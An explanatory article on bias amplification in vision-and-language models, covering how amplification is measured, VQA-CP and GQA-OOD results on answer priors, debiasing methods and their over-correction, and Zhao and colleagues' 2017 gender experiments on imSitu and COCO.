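# Bias amplification in vision-and-language models: why predictions favour common training answers more than the data does

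## What it means for a model to amplify a bias in its data

Bias amplification is the tendency of a trained model to produce outputs that are more skewed than the reference data, in the same direction. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on photographs of everyday activities. The cook was a man in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in 16% of the model's predictions for cooking.

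Researchers have since looked for the same effect in systems that answer questions about pictures, recognise objects, write captions and generate images. The effect is puzzling at first because models are trained to fit their data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why such a model would intensify a bias instead of simply representing it. "Bias" here means only an uneven frequency of answers, or an association between two labels such as "cooking" and "woman", and does not by itself imply a moral judgement. For example, most bananas in photographs are yellow, which is a bias in this sense.

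### Training data, priors and predictions

Developers train these models on a set of labelled images, the training data. People write the labels, such as "a woman cooking", or "2" as the answer to a question about the image. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely fit the labels. Developers keep a separate set of labelled images, the test data, out of training and use it to check how the model does on new images. Both sets usually come from one collection, so a given answer is about equally common in each.

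An answer's prior is how frequent it is before anyone looks at the image. Priors can be strong in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in an early and widely used VQA dataset, "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions beginning "How many", and "tennis" to 41% of those beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" gave 87% accuracy. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) tested a rule that ignores the image and gives the most common training answer for each type of question. The rule scored 35% on the whole dataset and 71% on the yes/no questions, compared with 61% and 82% for the best model they tested.

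An image is evidence that shifts the prior, but when the evidence is weak, the result still depends mostly on the prior. McClelland (2013) gives a simple case in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*. Half the people a friend might meet are women, and 80% of the women and 30% of the men have long hair. If the friend met someone with long hair, the probability that the person was a woman should rise from 50% to about 73%. If only one in ten of the people the friend might meet were women, the same evidence would raise the probability to only about 23%.

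A typical image classifier likewise assigns predicted probabilities to the possible answers, such as 73% for "woman" and 27% for "man". In most uses, however, the system has to return one answer, and it returns the one with the highest probability, called the top prediction. This step loses information, because a 73% probability and a 99% probability of "woman" both produce the answer "woman".

Priors still influence the answers of recent systems. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on pictures edited to give a familiar thing the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. When asked to count the parts, the models gave the usual number 39% of the time, although it was wrong for every edited picture.

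### Reproducing a skew and exceeding it

Suppose the cook is a woman in two thirds of a dataset's labelled cooking images. That is a bias in the data. A model that labels the cook as a woman in two thirds of the images reproduces the bias, one that does so in 84% amplifies it, and one that does so in 60% dampens it. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019) similarly distinguishes algorithms that "mirror" a dataset's bias from those that "amplify" it.

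Amplification is thus the difference between the skew in a model's predictions and the skew in the labels. As Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, a score of zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, which may be very biased. A negative score means that the model has dampened the bias. We cannot use a measure of amplification to judge whether two thirds was an acceptable figure in the first place.

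### Answer frequency and association

The skew itself can be of two kinds, and a model may amplify one without the other.

A dataset can be skewed in how often a single answer occurs. The appendix to *VQA* (2015), which introduced the dataset mentioned above, reports that "yes" makes up 22.8% of all answers and "no" 15.4%. The most common number is "2" at 3.2%, followed by "1" at 1.9% and "3" at 1.7%. A model amplifies this kind of skew if it gives the common answer more often than that answer is correct. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) defines amplification for a model that chooses between two classes as the rate at which it predicts a class minus the rate at which the class occurs.

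Two labels are associated when they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) use an invented set of 80 images: 30 women painting, 10 women not painting, 10 men painting and 30 men not painting. The set has equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of images with and without painting, but 75% of the painters are women. Suppose a model recognises gender perfectly but reports painting for 35 of the women and 5 of the men. It reports painting 40 times, as often as painting occurs, so checking answer frequencies would not reveal the problem. But women make up 87.5% of the people it reports as painting, compared with 75% in the data.

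Definitions in the literature tend to be of one kind or the other. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English language learners, defines bias amplification as disparities between groups that are larger in the predictions than in the training data. This definition is based on the association between group and score, so a model that gave every group the more common score slightly too often would not count as amplifying bias.

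In visual question answering (VQA), the frequency of an answer depends on the question. The answer "2" is rare overall but dominant among answers to "How many" questions. Goyal and colleagues concluded that making all answers equally common across a dataset would not remove its priors, since the answer to "Is there a clock" would still usually be "yes" (98% of the time in their data) and the answer to "Is the man standing" would still usually be "no" (69%). Removing these priors requires balancing the answers within each question. Statements about answer frequency in VQA therefore normally refer to one type of question.

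### Why accuracy can exaggerate a majority

A case with no evidence about gender helps explain part of why models amplify bias. Suppose a model is shown 100 images, 66 of women and 34 of men, in which nothing visible indicates the person's gender, for example because each person stands with their back to the camera in a heavy coat. The model must answer "woman" or "man" for every image and can rely only on the prior from its training.

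If the model always answers "woman", it is right 66% of the time, but its outputs are 100% women where the labels are 66% women. If it instead guesses at random in the proportion 66 to 34, its outputs approximately match the ratio in the data. But it then gets only 66% of the women right (about 44 images) and 34% of the men (about 12). Its accuracy is 0.66² + 0.34² = 0.5512, or about 55%, which is eleven points lower than if it always answers "woman".

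No compromise between these policies beats the flat answer. Let *q* be the share of images for which the model answers "woman". With no evidence to tell the images apart, its expected accuracy is

0.66*q* + 0.34(1 − *q*) = 0.34 + 0.32*q*,

which climbs in a straight line and is highest when *q* is 1. If *p* stands for the majority's share in place of 0.66, the slope of the line is 2*p* − 1, and this is positive for any majority, however slim. With 51 women and 49 men the most accurate policy would still be to answer "woman" 100 times. The gain over tossing a coin would be a single point of accuracy, and the exaggeration would be 49 points, more than in the 66-to-34 case.

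Psychologists call the two policies maximising and probability matching. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) do the same calculation for a choice between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. Maximising wins 70% of the rounds and matching wins 58%. In their experiments, adult humans tended to match or fall between the two strategies when there were only two options. Guinea baboons generally maximised. Like the baboons, a classifier built for accuracy generally maximises. Zhao and colleagues note that in the simplest case, where one label dominates, a classifier trained purely for accuracy learns to always predict that label.

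The example is extreme, since most images contain some evidence about the answer. When the evidence is partial, the exaggeration is smaller but may not disappear, as Leino and colleagues calculated for simple classifiers. The example still shows that a model can amplify a bias without malfunctioning, because predicting the majority answer more often than it occurs can be the most accurate strategy available.

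Suppose the model assigns each of the 100 images a 66% probability of "woman". These probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the prediction is right, and their average matches the 66% in the data. The skew grows to 100% only when the system has to choose one word for each image. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about forced choices, but it also reports some amplification in a real model's predicted probabilities, so forced choices don't fully explain the effect.

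### What the predictions are compared with

Measuring amplification requires a comparison distribution, a set of frequencies against which to judge the predictions. Researchers have used the training labels, the true labels of the test images, and statistics from outside the dataset, and the choice can change whether a model counts as amplifying a bias.

Zhao and colleagues compared predictions with the training labels. This avoids having to label the test images, but it requires assuming that they resemble the training images. Suppose that women make up 66% of the training images and 55% of the test images, and that a model answers "woman" for 60% of the test images. The model has reduced the skew by six points relative to the training labels, but amplified it by five relative to the test labels. The difference between training and test proportions is normally small when a dataset is split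 at random, but some datasets are designed to make it large. Agrawal and colleagues rearranged VQA data so that the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

Measured amplification can also depend on which training examples are used for comparison. Seshadri and colleagues found that 10% of the engineers pictured by the image generator Stable Diffusion were women. Women appeared in 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption, which suggests that the model heavily amplified the bias. But the researchers' prompts did not mention gender, and when they counted only the training images whose captions also did not mention it, the share was 10%, which suggests no amplification.

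Hall and colleagues, like Leino and colleagues, compared predictions with the true labels of the test images. Wang and Russakovsky stress that a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification under this comparison, because its predictions have the same frequencies and associations as the labels. This does not hold for other comparisons. In the case just described, a perfect model would answer "woman" for 55% of the test images, and so would show eleven points of dampening relative to the training labels.

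A model can have zero bias amplification and still be wrong often. The random guesser in the 66-to-34 example mistakes about 22 women for men and about 22 men for women, and these errors cancel in the total. Wang and Russakovsky add that comparing predictions with the data makes sense only where a true label exists and matching it is desirable. That is the case when a model predicts whether a photograph contains an oven, but not when it predicts who will commit a crime.

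Outside statistics can serve as the baseline when no true label exists or the training data is unavailable. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in a missing word, on sentences that link pronouns to occupations. These sentences have no correct answer, so they scored the same outputs against several baselines. The score for how much occupations skewed the choice of pronoun was +0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against counts from English Wikipedia, which is part of the text used to train the underlying model, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The negative score counts as dampening, but the model still leaned towards "he" overall. The score didn't show this because amplification in some occupations offset reduction in others.

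Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) also compared models' answers with labour statistics in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. In a test similar to the example of 100 images above, they showed four current models pictures of faceless or obscured workers and required them to guess "male" or "female". Every model answered "male" for every image of a chef, as would be expected if they always named the majority, since 26% of chefs in the United States are women. But the models also answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the images of hairdressers, 92% of whom are women. Compared with the labour force, the models' answers amplified the male majority among chefs and reversed the female majority among hairdressers. Labour statistics are not enough to determine whether the answers for hairdressers also differ from the models' training data.

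## Visual question answering: counting questions when answer frequencies change

On an ordinary VQA dataset, a model that answers "2" to most "How many" questions scores fairly well, because "2" is as common in the test as in training. We therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether it used the image. Agrawal and colleagues built their rearranged dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), to remove this advantage. They reasoned that a model that can recognise colours should recognise that a dog is black even if "white" was the usual answer in training.

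### How VQA-CP changes the answers

The researchers pooled the training and validation questions of an existing dataset and grouped questions that had the same answer and the same type, defined by their first few words. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into one group if both answers were "white", but into different groups if one was "white" and the other "black". An algorithm then assigned each whole group to either the new training set or the new test set. It chose training groups that covered as many of the words in the test questions and answers as possible, so that few would be new to the models. About a third of the data went into the test set.

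As a result, a question type and a particular answer to it do not appear together in both the training and test sets, except where the people who wrote the answers disagreed. The same answer can still occur in both sets for questions that begin alike, because "How many people are" and "How many people are in" count as separate types. All the images come from the same collection. Agrawal and colleagues made two versions, one from each of the first two editions of the VQA dataset. The second has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

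They then trained five models on ordinary VQA data and again on VQA-CP, and did the same for the rule that gives each question type its most common training answer. The table shows the percentage accuracies for the second version.

| System | All questions, VQA v2 | All questions, VQA-CP v2 | Number questions, VQA v2 | Number questions, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 | 27.0 | 11.7 |
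| Network that sees only the question | 43.0 | 16.0 | 31.0 | 11.6 |
| Basic network with question and image | 51.6 | 19.7 | 34.4 | 11.4 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6 | 27.5 | 33.2 | 11.9 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 | 34.6 | 11.1 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 59.7 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 12.0 |

Every system lost between 23 and 32 points. On questions with numerical answers, the strongest model scored 12%, about the same as the network that was given no image. In the first version of VQA-CP, all the models' accuracy on "Is there a" questions fell by about 70%. The usual answer to these questions was "no" in training and "yes" in the test, and the models tended to answer "no".

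These early models are included here because of the kind of mistake they made. The strongest of them won a 2016 competition, and later systems are far more accurate.

### BAN's answers to "How many" questions

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which wrong answers a model gave. For VQA-CP questions starting with "How many", Kafle and colleagues charted the frequencies of the training answers, the true test answers and the test predictions of BAN (Bilinear Attention Networks), a leading VQA model of 2018. The common training answers made up an even larger share of BAN's predictions than of the training data. Kafle and colleagues called this bias amplification and noted that Zhao and colleagues had found a similar result in role labelling, the task of naming an activity and who or what takes part in it.

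The evidence is a single chart in a review article. It covers one question type and one model, and the article gives no summary statistic, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The chart also does not show whether BAN would behave the same way on questions about colours or sports.

In an invented example, "2" makes up 40% of the training answers to "How many" questions, 20% of the true test answers and 50% of a model's test answers. The model gives "2" 30 percentage points more often than it is correct. A model that merely reproduced the training frequencies would still give "2" 20 points too often, so only the other 10 points exceed the skew in the training data. Kafle and colleagues' claim is about this excess over the training data.

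In VQA-CP, if "2" is the right answer for fewer test images than training images, a model that uses the images well should give it less often than in training. Even a share slightly above the training figure would therefore suggest that the images had little influence on many of the answers, as in the earlier example of people in heavy coats. But the chart shows only BAN's top predictions. Its predicted probabilities would be needed to tell whether the excess arose when the model had to choose a single answer.

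### Why a fall in accuracy is not enough

According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine images and text, performance drops on VQA-CP directly reveal the extent of "shortcut learning", a term for relying on patterns such as the usual answer to a type of question. But a model can rely on such a pattern without amplifying it, and accuracy does not distinguish the two cases, as the two guessing policies in the heavy-coats example show.

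In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) tested a program that picks answers at random, in proportion to their training frequencies for each question type. This program does not amplify the training skew, yet its accuracy fell from 38% on questions held out from the VQA-CP training set to 10% on the test set. Always giving the most common training answer exaggerates the skew as far as possible, and the accuracy of this rule fell by a similar amount, from 32% on VQA v2 to 9% on VQA-CP v2. Because accuracy drops sharply in both cases, distinguishing the two policies requires counting their answers.

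Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, counted answers in the ordinary VQA data. "2" made up 31% of the training answers to "how many" questions in the first version of the dataset and 27% in the second. When models answered these questions wrongly, a large portion of their answers were "2", "1" or "3", which were also the most common answers in training. This suggests that the models relied on how common answers were in training, but it is not conclusive, because a model could also wrongly answer "2" simply by miscounting three birds.

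Guo and colleagues also proposed a "language prior score". For each answer to each question type, it is

(1 − *P*) × σ(*s*),

where *P* is the fraction of the model's uses of that answer that are correct, *s* is the answer's share of the training data, and σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The overall score is an average over answers and question types. The function σ gives the training share little influence, since it rises only from 0.50 for an answer that hardly occurs in training to 0.73 for one that is the only training answer. The score therefore depends mainly on how often a model's answers are wrong, and does not measure how much more often an answer occurs in the predictions than in the data.

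Seeing the image helped much less with counting than with naming animals. On "how many" questions in the first edition, the score (multiplied by 100) was 50.4 for a model that never saw the image and 49.9 for a strong model that did. On "what animal" questions, the corresponding scores were 54.5 and 33.8. This difference may be why the prior had so much influence on counting answers.

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) introduced a different score along with a dataset of the same name, which contains 22.7 million automatically generated questions about photographs. *Visual Question Answering with Prior Class Semantics* (2020) defines this "distribution" score as the chi-square distance between predicted and true answers over groups of questions. A group might contain all the questions about the colour of apples. The usual chi-square statistic squares the difference between each answer's predicted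 and true frequency, divides it by the true frequency and adds up the results. Lower scores mean a closer match. Hudson and Manning obtained 21.6 for always giving the most common answer in each group, 17.9 for a model that saw only the question, and 5.3 for the best model they tested.

The models that used both image and question thus came closer to the true frequencies. But squaring the differences removes their direction, so a model that gives "red" ten points too often can get the same score as one that gives it ten points too rarely. A poor score could therefore result from either amplification or dampening.

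### Common and rare answers in GQA-OOD

In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) tested models on rare answers without changing the training data. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, uses the GQA training set and divides the evaluation questions by how common the correct answer is within its group. They kept only groups in which answer frequencies were clearly uneven. An answer is in the "tail" if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group, and in the "head" otherwise. The validation set has 33,882 questions with a head answer and 17,163 with a tail answer.

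All the models were less accurate on tail questions than on head questions. The best model, LXMERT, was pretrained on a large collection of images and sentences. It answered 58% of head questions and 50% of tail questions correctly, while BAN answered 52% and 47%.

Kervadec and colleagues also measured how often a model gave a head answer when the correct answer was in the tail. LXMERT did so for 25% of tail questions. When the researchers narrowed the tail to answers that occurred at most 0.3 times as often as average, and left the head unchanged, the figure rose to 42%. Most of the other models were also more likely to give a common answer when the correct one was rarer. One test image shows a man on a bridge, with the question "What is the man on?" LXMERT answered correctly, but BAN answered "bicycle" and a model that saw only the question answered "skateboard".

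These errors follow the data's skew, but they do not show that a model gives head answers too often overall, because it can also give rare answers where common ones are correct. LXMERT gave head answers to 25% of the tail questions, or about 8% of all validation questions. According to Kervadec and colleagues' breakdown of its answers, it made the opposite error, giving a rarer answer in place of a head answer, on about 10% of all questions. By this count, LXMERT gave head answers slightly less often than they were correct. It could still have given particular head answers too often, since the calculation treats the whole head as one category.

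The exception to the pattern was a model given the dataset's own list of the objects in each image, with their attributes and relationships, instead of the photograph. Its accuracy hardly changed with the rarity of the answer, and neither did its tendency to give head answers to tail questions. This supports the idea that models rely on the prior when their visual information is unclear. However, the test favoured this model, because the GQA questions come from the same lists.

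Answer frequencies in the training data also affected accuracy, mainly on rare answers. Hudson and Manning had made GQA's answers more even by removing some of the questions with common answers. Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn, a widely used 2018 model, on this balanced data and on subsets of the original, more skewed data. Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.7% with the balanced data and 59.8% with the original, but accuracy on the rarest answers was higher with the balanced data, at 24.6% compared with 18.3%.

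### Debiasing methods and over-correction

VQA-CP led many researchers to look for training methods that would make models rely less on the prior. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced one influential method, LMH (Learned-Mixin +H), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first train a "bias-only" model that predicts the answer from the question type alone. They then combine its predictions with the main model's and adjust only the main model so that the combination fits the training answers. The bias-only model already accounts for the fact that "2" is common, so the main model gains little from learning it. At test time, they use the main model alone.

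If *p* is the main model's probability for an answer and *b* is the bias-only model's, the combined probability is proportional to

*p* × *b*^*g*,

where *g* is a weight that the main model sets for each question. An invented example shows what this does to the prior. Suppose that 80% of the training answers to some question type are "yes", and that the images contain no useful evidence. The bias-only model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and the combination must also give it 80% to fit the data. If *g* is 1, the main model has to assign 50% to each answer, so it has no prior of its own. If *g* is 2, the main model has to assign only 20% to "yes". On its own, it would then answer "no" every time, and the method would have reversed the bias it was meant to remove.

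The main model could also avoid the intended effect by setting *g* to zero and learning the prior itself, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty (the "H" in the name) that increases the influence of the bias-only model. A simpler version of the method, with *g* fixed at 1, had already over-corrected in their experiment on text. They added an artificial clue to sentences that a model had to sort into three classes. When the clue was uninformative, an unbiased model would have given the class indicated by the clue an average probability of 33%. The simpler version gave it 22.5%, and the version with a learned *g* gave it 34.5%.

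*Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (Si, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares the answers of UpDn, UpDn trained with LMH, and a version that adds the paper's own method, MMBS. MMBS shuffles the words of a training question or removes the words that identify its type, then trains the model to represent the altered and original questions similarly, so that it relies less on the opening words. The table gives the reported accuracies in per cent. As is usual in this research, the models were trained separately for each of the two datasets.

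| Model | All questions, VQA-CP v2 | Number questions, VQA-CP v2 | All questions, VQA v2 | Number questions, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.7 | 11.9 | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| UpDn with LMH | 52.0 | 31.1 | 56.4 | 37.6 |
| UpDn with LMH and MMBS | 56.4 | 43.8 | 61.9 | 40.3 |

On VQA-CP, UpDn tended to give the most frequent training answers. LMH reduced this tendency, and adding MMBS brought the answer frequencies closest to those of the test set. On ordinary VQA v2, however, LMH over-corrected. It answered "How many" questions with "2" and "1", the most common training answers, much less often than those answers were correct. Because they are common in VQA v2, avoiding them made the model less accurate. Adding MMBS restored frequencies close to the true ones. On "Is the" questions, for which "yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2, all three models gave balanced answers.

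A method can score well on VQA-CP by over-correcting, because of how the dataset was made. Teney and colleagues showed that, for a given question type, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa. They wrote a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that are rare in training. It answered 83% of yes/no questions and 49% of number questions correctly in the VQA-CP test, better than any published method in their comparison. On questions held out from the training set, it scored only 55% and 11%.

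They also took an ordinary trained UpDn model and used its second choice of answer for every question. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43% to 82% on the test set but fell from 79% to 44% on the held-out training questions. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, can miss such reversals because the answers there are more balanced. VQA-CP also has no separate validation set, and most researchers, including Clark and colleagues and Si and colleagues, chose their settings or final models using the test set itself. This favours whatever degree of over-correction scores best on the test.

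Kervadec and colleagues found that three debiasing methods did not help UpDn with rare answers in GQA-OOD. One was LMH, used without its penalty because the penalty made results worse on this data. With this version, UpDn gave common answers less often, but its accuracy fell from 42% to 32% on questions with rare answers (the tail) and from 49% to 36% on those with common answers (the head). The gap narrowed only because accuracy fell further on the head. GQA's distribution score, which measures the mismatch between predicted and true answer frequencies, rose slightly from 1.8 to 2.1.

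### Later results on the same splits

Later models were more accurate on VQA-CP, but their accuracy still fell by about as much when answer frequencies changed. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, tested ViLBERT and ALBEF, two models pretrained on millions of captioned images. The best version of ALBEF scored 72% on VQA v2 and 50% on VQA-CP v2, a drop of 22 points. ViLBERT dropped 24 points, from 67% to 43%. When the researchers trained ViLBERT on VQA v2 and tested it on another dataset, Visual Genome, it answered "2" to many questions whose correct answer was "1". More recent models also rely on priors to some extent, including all but one of those tested for *VLind-Bench* (2024).

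Specialised methods reduced the drop much further. In a comparison by Si and colleagues, CF-VQA raised UpDn's overall accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 40% to 54% with no loss on VQA v2. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. On number questions it rose only from 12% to 13%. The best method in the comparison, MUTANT, generates extra training examples by altering images and questions. It almost eliminated the difference between the two datasets, scoring 69.5% on VQA-CP v2 and 70.2% on VQA v2. Si and colleagues point out that such methods even out the answer frequencies in training, and so avoid the problem of learning from skewed data that VQA-CP was meant to pose.

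## Role labelling and object recognition: the 2017 gender experiments

Zhao and colleagues' 2017 experiments cover 212 activities and 66 kinds of object, with a number for each, whereas the evidence on BAN is a single chart. The experiments measure an association between two labels, such as how often a model labels the person as a woman in the images it labels as cooking. The paper won the best long paper award at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, and most later measures of bias amplification build on its score or respond to it.

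### Where the gender labels came from

The first experiment used imSitu, a dataset for visual semantic role labelling (role labelling for short) that Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi introduced in *Situation Recognition* (2016). A typical description has "cooking" as the activity, "woman" as the agent who performs it, "vegetable" as the food, "pan" as the container and "kitchen" as the place.

To build imSitu, the researchers chose verbs that people could recognise in pictures and searched Google Images for phrases containing them. Crowd workers removed images that did not show the activity, leaving on average about 7% of the search results. Three workers then filled in the roles for each remaining image, and at least two of them agreed on 77% of the roles. The finished dataset had about 126,000 images of 504 activities, with 200 to 400 images for most activities. The shares of women and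 men in imSitu therefore reflect what a search engine returned for certain English phrases, and are not estimates of how often women and men cook or drive.

Zhao and colleagues removed activities that do not centre on people, such as wagging, which left 212 activities and about 60,000 images. They looked only at the agent's gender, which crowd workers had labelled "man" or "woman" based on their perception. Men were the majority in 65% of the activities, with an average share of 71%. In almost half the activities, one gender had a share of at least 70%. Shopping, microwaving and washing leaned towards women, and driving, shooting and coaching towards men.

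The second experiment used COCO, a standard collection of photographs for object recognition. COCO labels 80 kinds of object but does not distinguish men from women, so Zhao and colleagues took gender from each image's five captions. If any caption contained "man" or "woman", they gave the image that label, and they dropped images whose captions mentioned both. A photograph whose captions mentioned only "a surfer" had no gender label, even if the surfer was plainly a woman. They also dropped objects that rarely appeared with people, which left 66. Men appeared more often than women with 87% of these objects, including snowboards and boats, while women appeared more often with knives, forks and spoons.

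### Scoring the activity and the person together

Both experiments used a conditional random field, a model that scores whole combinations of labels instead of choosing each label separately. A neural network first turns the image *i* into a list of numbers, *f*. In role labelling, the probability of a complete description is then proportional to

ψ(*v*, *i*) × ∏ ψ(*v*, *e*, *n*, *i*),

where *v* is the activity and the product runs over its roles *e* and the nouns *n* that fill them. Each factor ψ has the form exp(*w*·*f* + *b*). As Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues explain in *Commonly Uncommon* (2016), the model learns a separate set of weights for every combination of activity, role and noun. It has one set for a woman as the agent of cooking and another for a man as the agent of cooking.

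The term *w*·*f* depends on the image, but the constant *b* does not, so *b* can act as a prior. If the training data contains twice as many women cooking as men cooking, the model can fit that imbalance partly by giving the combination of woman and cooking a larger *b*. The COCO model works the same way, with a factor for each pairing of a gender and an object.

A frequent pairing in the training data can change a prediction. Suppose an unclear image shows a man cooking, and its appearance favours cooking over repairing and a man over a woman, each by 3 to 2. In the training data, the two activities are equally common, but women make up two thirds of the people cooking and one fifth of those repairing something.

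| Description | Support from the image | Gender's share of the activity in training | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman cooking | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2/3 | 4.0 | 32% |
| Man cooking | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1/3 | 3.0 | 24% |
| Woman repairing | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1/5 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Man repairing | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4/5 | 4.8 | 38% |

The image best supports the correct label, "man cooking", but the model outputs "man repairing". If repairing were not an option, it would output "woman cooking". Either error leaves one fewer man among the predicted cooks and raises women's share of them.

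Joint scoring is useful because such associations are usually informative. A long, thin object in a cook's hand is probably a spatula, even if the picture is too blurred to show it. Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi found that joint scoring was more accurate than separate models for activities and objects, with 72.7% against 64.1% on objects and 32.3% against 31.1% on activities. In slides for a talk, Zhao and colleagues gave "Good for accuracy" as the explanation for the exaggerated share of women among cooks.

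An activity accuracy of 32%, with 504 activities to choose from, also means that the model was often uncertain what an image showed, which gives the prior more influence. Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues found that accuracy fell on images involving a pairing of role and noun with fewer than ten training examples. These made up 35% of imSitu's development set (held-out images used while building a model). Because each combination has its own weights, the model has to learn "man cooking" from half as many images as "woman cooking", and examples of men driving do little to help.

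### The co-occurrence score

To measure the association between an activity or object *o* and a gender *g*, Zhao and colleagues defined a bias score:

*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *g*′).

Here *c*(*o*, *g*) is the number of images with both labels, and the sum runs over all genders *g*′ in the data. The score is the gender's share of the activity's images. With two genders, a score of 0.5 means no association.

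They calculated the score once from the training labels, written *b*\*, and once from the model's predictions on new images, written *b̃*. For women and cooking, *b*\* was 0.66 and *b̃* was 0.84, so the amplification was 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. The mean amplification is

(1/|*O*|) Σ [*b̃*(*o*, *g*) − *b*\*(*o*, *g*)],

where |*O*| is the number of activities or objects, and the sum includes only pairs for which *b*\*(*o*, *g*) is greater than 1/|*G*|, |*G*| being the number of genders. With two genders, each activity enters the sum once, through whichever gender was the majority in training. The result is the average change in the majority's share. This is the co-occurrence score, which Wang and Russakovsky later named BiasAmp-MALS.

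Two other activities that Zhao and colleagues mention show how the calculation works. Men's share of serving fell from 0.402 in training to 0.122 in the predictions. Women were the majority, so the calculation uses their share, which rose from 0.598 to 0.878, or +0.280. Men's share of tuning rose from 0.878 to 1, or +0.122. The mean for cooking, serving and tuning is (0.180 + 0.280 + 0.122) / 3 = 0.194. These three are striking cases, and the mean for all 212 activities was about a quarter of that.

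The paper's abstract describes cooking differently, as "over 33% more likely to involve females than males" in training, and states that the model increases this disparity to 68%. These figures are the percentage-point gaps between women's and men's shares: 66 − 33 = 33 in training and 84 − 16 = 68 in the predictions. Taken literally, "33% more likely" would mean four women for every three men, but the data had two women for every man. The first figure is also easy to confuse with men's share of the training images, which was 33%. The gap roughly doubled because women's share rose while men's fell by the same amount.

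### How far the predictions exceeded the data

On the imSitu development set, the majority gender's share was on average five percentage points higher in the predictions than in the training labels, a mean amplification of 0.050. Zhao and colleagues report that 97 of the 212 activities (45.75%) showed amplification.

That percentage is weak evidence by itself. The average activity has fewer than 60 development images, so its share of women or men would vary somewhat between samples even with perfect labels. If a model only reproduced the training shares, about half of the activities would look amplified by chance. The case for amplification depends on the increases in bias being larger than the decreases.

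The paper's other figures imply much larger rises in the amplified activities. The predicted share differed from the training share by more than five points in 154 activities. Only 97 activities were amplified, so the majority gender's share must have fallen by more than five points in at least 57. For the overall mean still to be +5, the share in the amplified activities must have risen by about 14 points or more on average. This conflicts with the slides for the talk, where Zhao and colleagues put the proportion amplified at about 70% for both activities and objects, which would mean smaller rises spread over more activities.

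A modest mean can thus result from large movements in both directions. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) criticise the score because rises and falls cancel out. The score also does not separate errors about gender from errors about the activity, a fault that Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure addresses.

Amplification was greater where the training data was more skewed. Mean amplification was 0.072 for activities in which one gender had a training share above 0.7. In the earlier example of people in heavy coats, by contrast, the slimmest majority led to the greatest exaggeration. The difference probably arises because most real images contain some evidence of gender. A prior of 51% is then too weak to change many predictions, while a prior of 80% can outweigh a good deal of evidence.

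The results for COCO were similar. About 66% of the objects showed amplification, and the mean amplification was 0.081 for objects with a training share above 0.7. Men's share rose by more than ten points for keyboards and computer mice, which already appeared more often with men in the training data. Women's share rose for knives, forks and spoons.

Zhao and colleagues give two figures for the mean amplification over all COCO objects on the development set: 0.036 in the text and 0.032 in the table of results. They seem to have used the table's figure later, because the 31.3% reduction they report for their correction method follows from 0.032, not 0.036. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the conclusion that the model amplified the skew. On the test set, the mean was 0.040.

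The experiments do not establish that joint scoring caused the amplification, because Zhao and colleagues did not test a model that chooses each label separately. They note that it is unclear whether other kinds of model would amplify more or less. They also counted only top predictions, whereas Jia and colleagues later examined the predicted probabilities for the same task.

### Correcting a whole batch of predictions

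Zhao and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce the amplification without retraining the model. Their method, Reducing Bias Amplification (RBA), requires each gender's share of an activity in the predictions to stay within a margin of its share in the training labels. They set the margin at five percentage points. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training labels, so they should make up between 28% and 38% of the predicted cooks.

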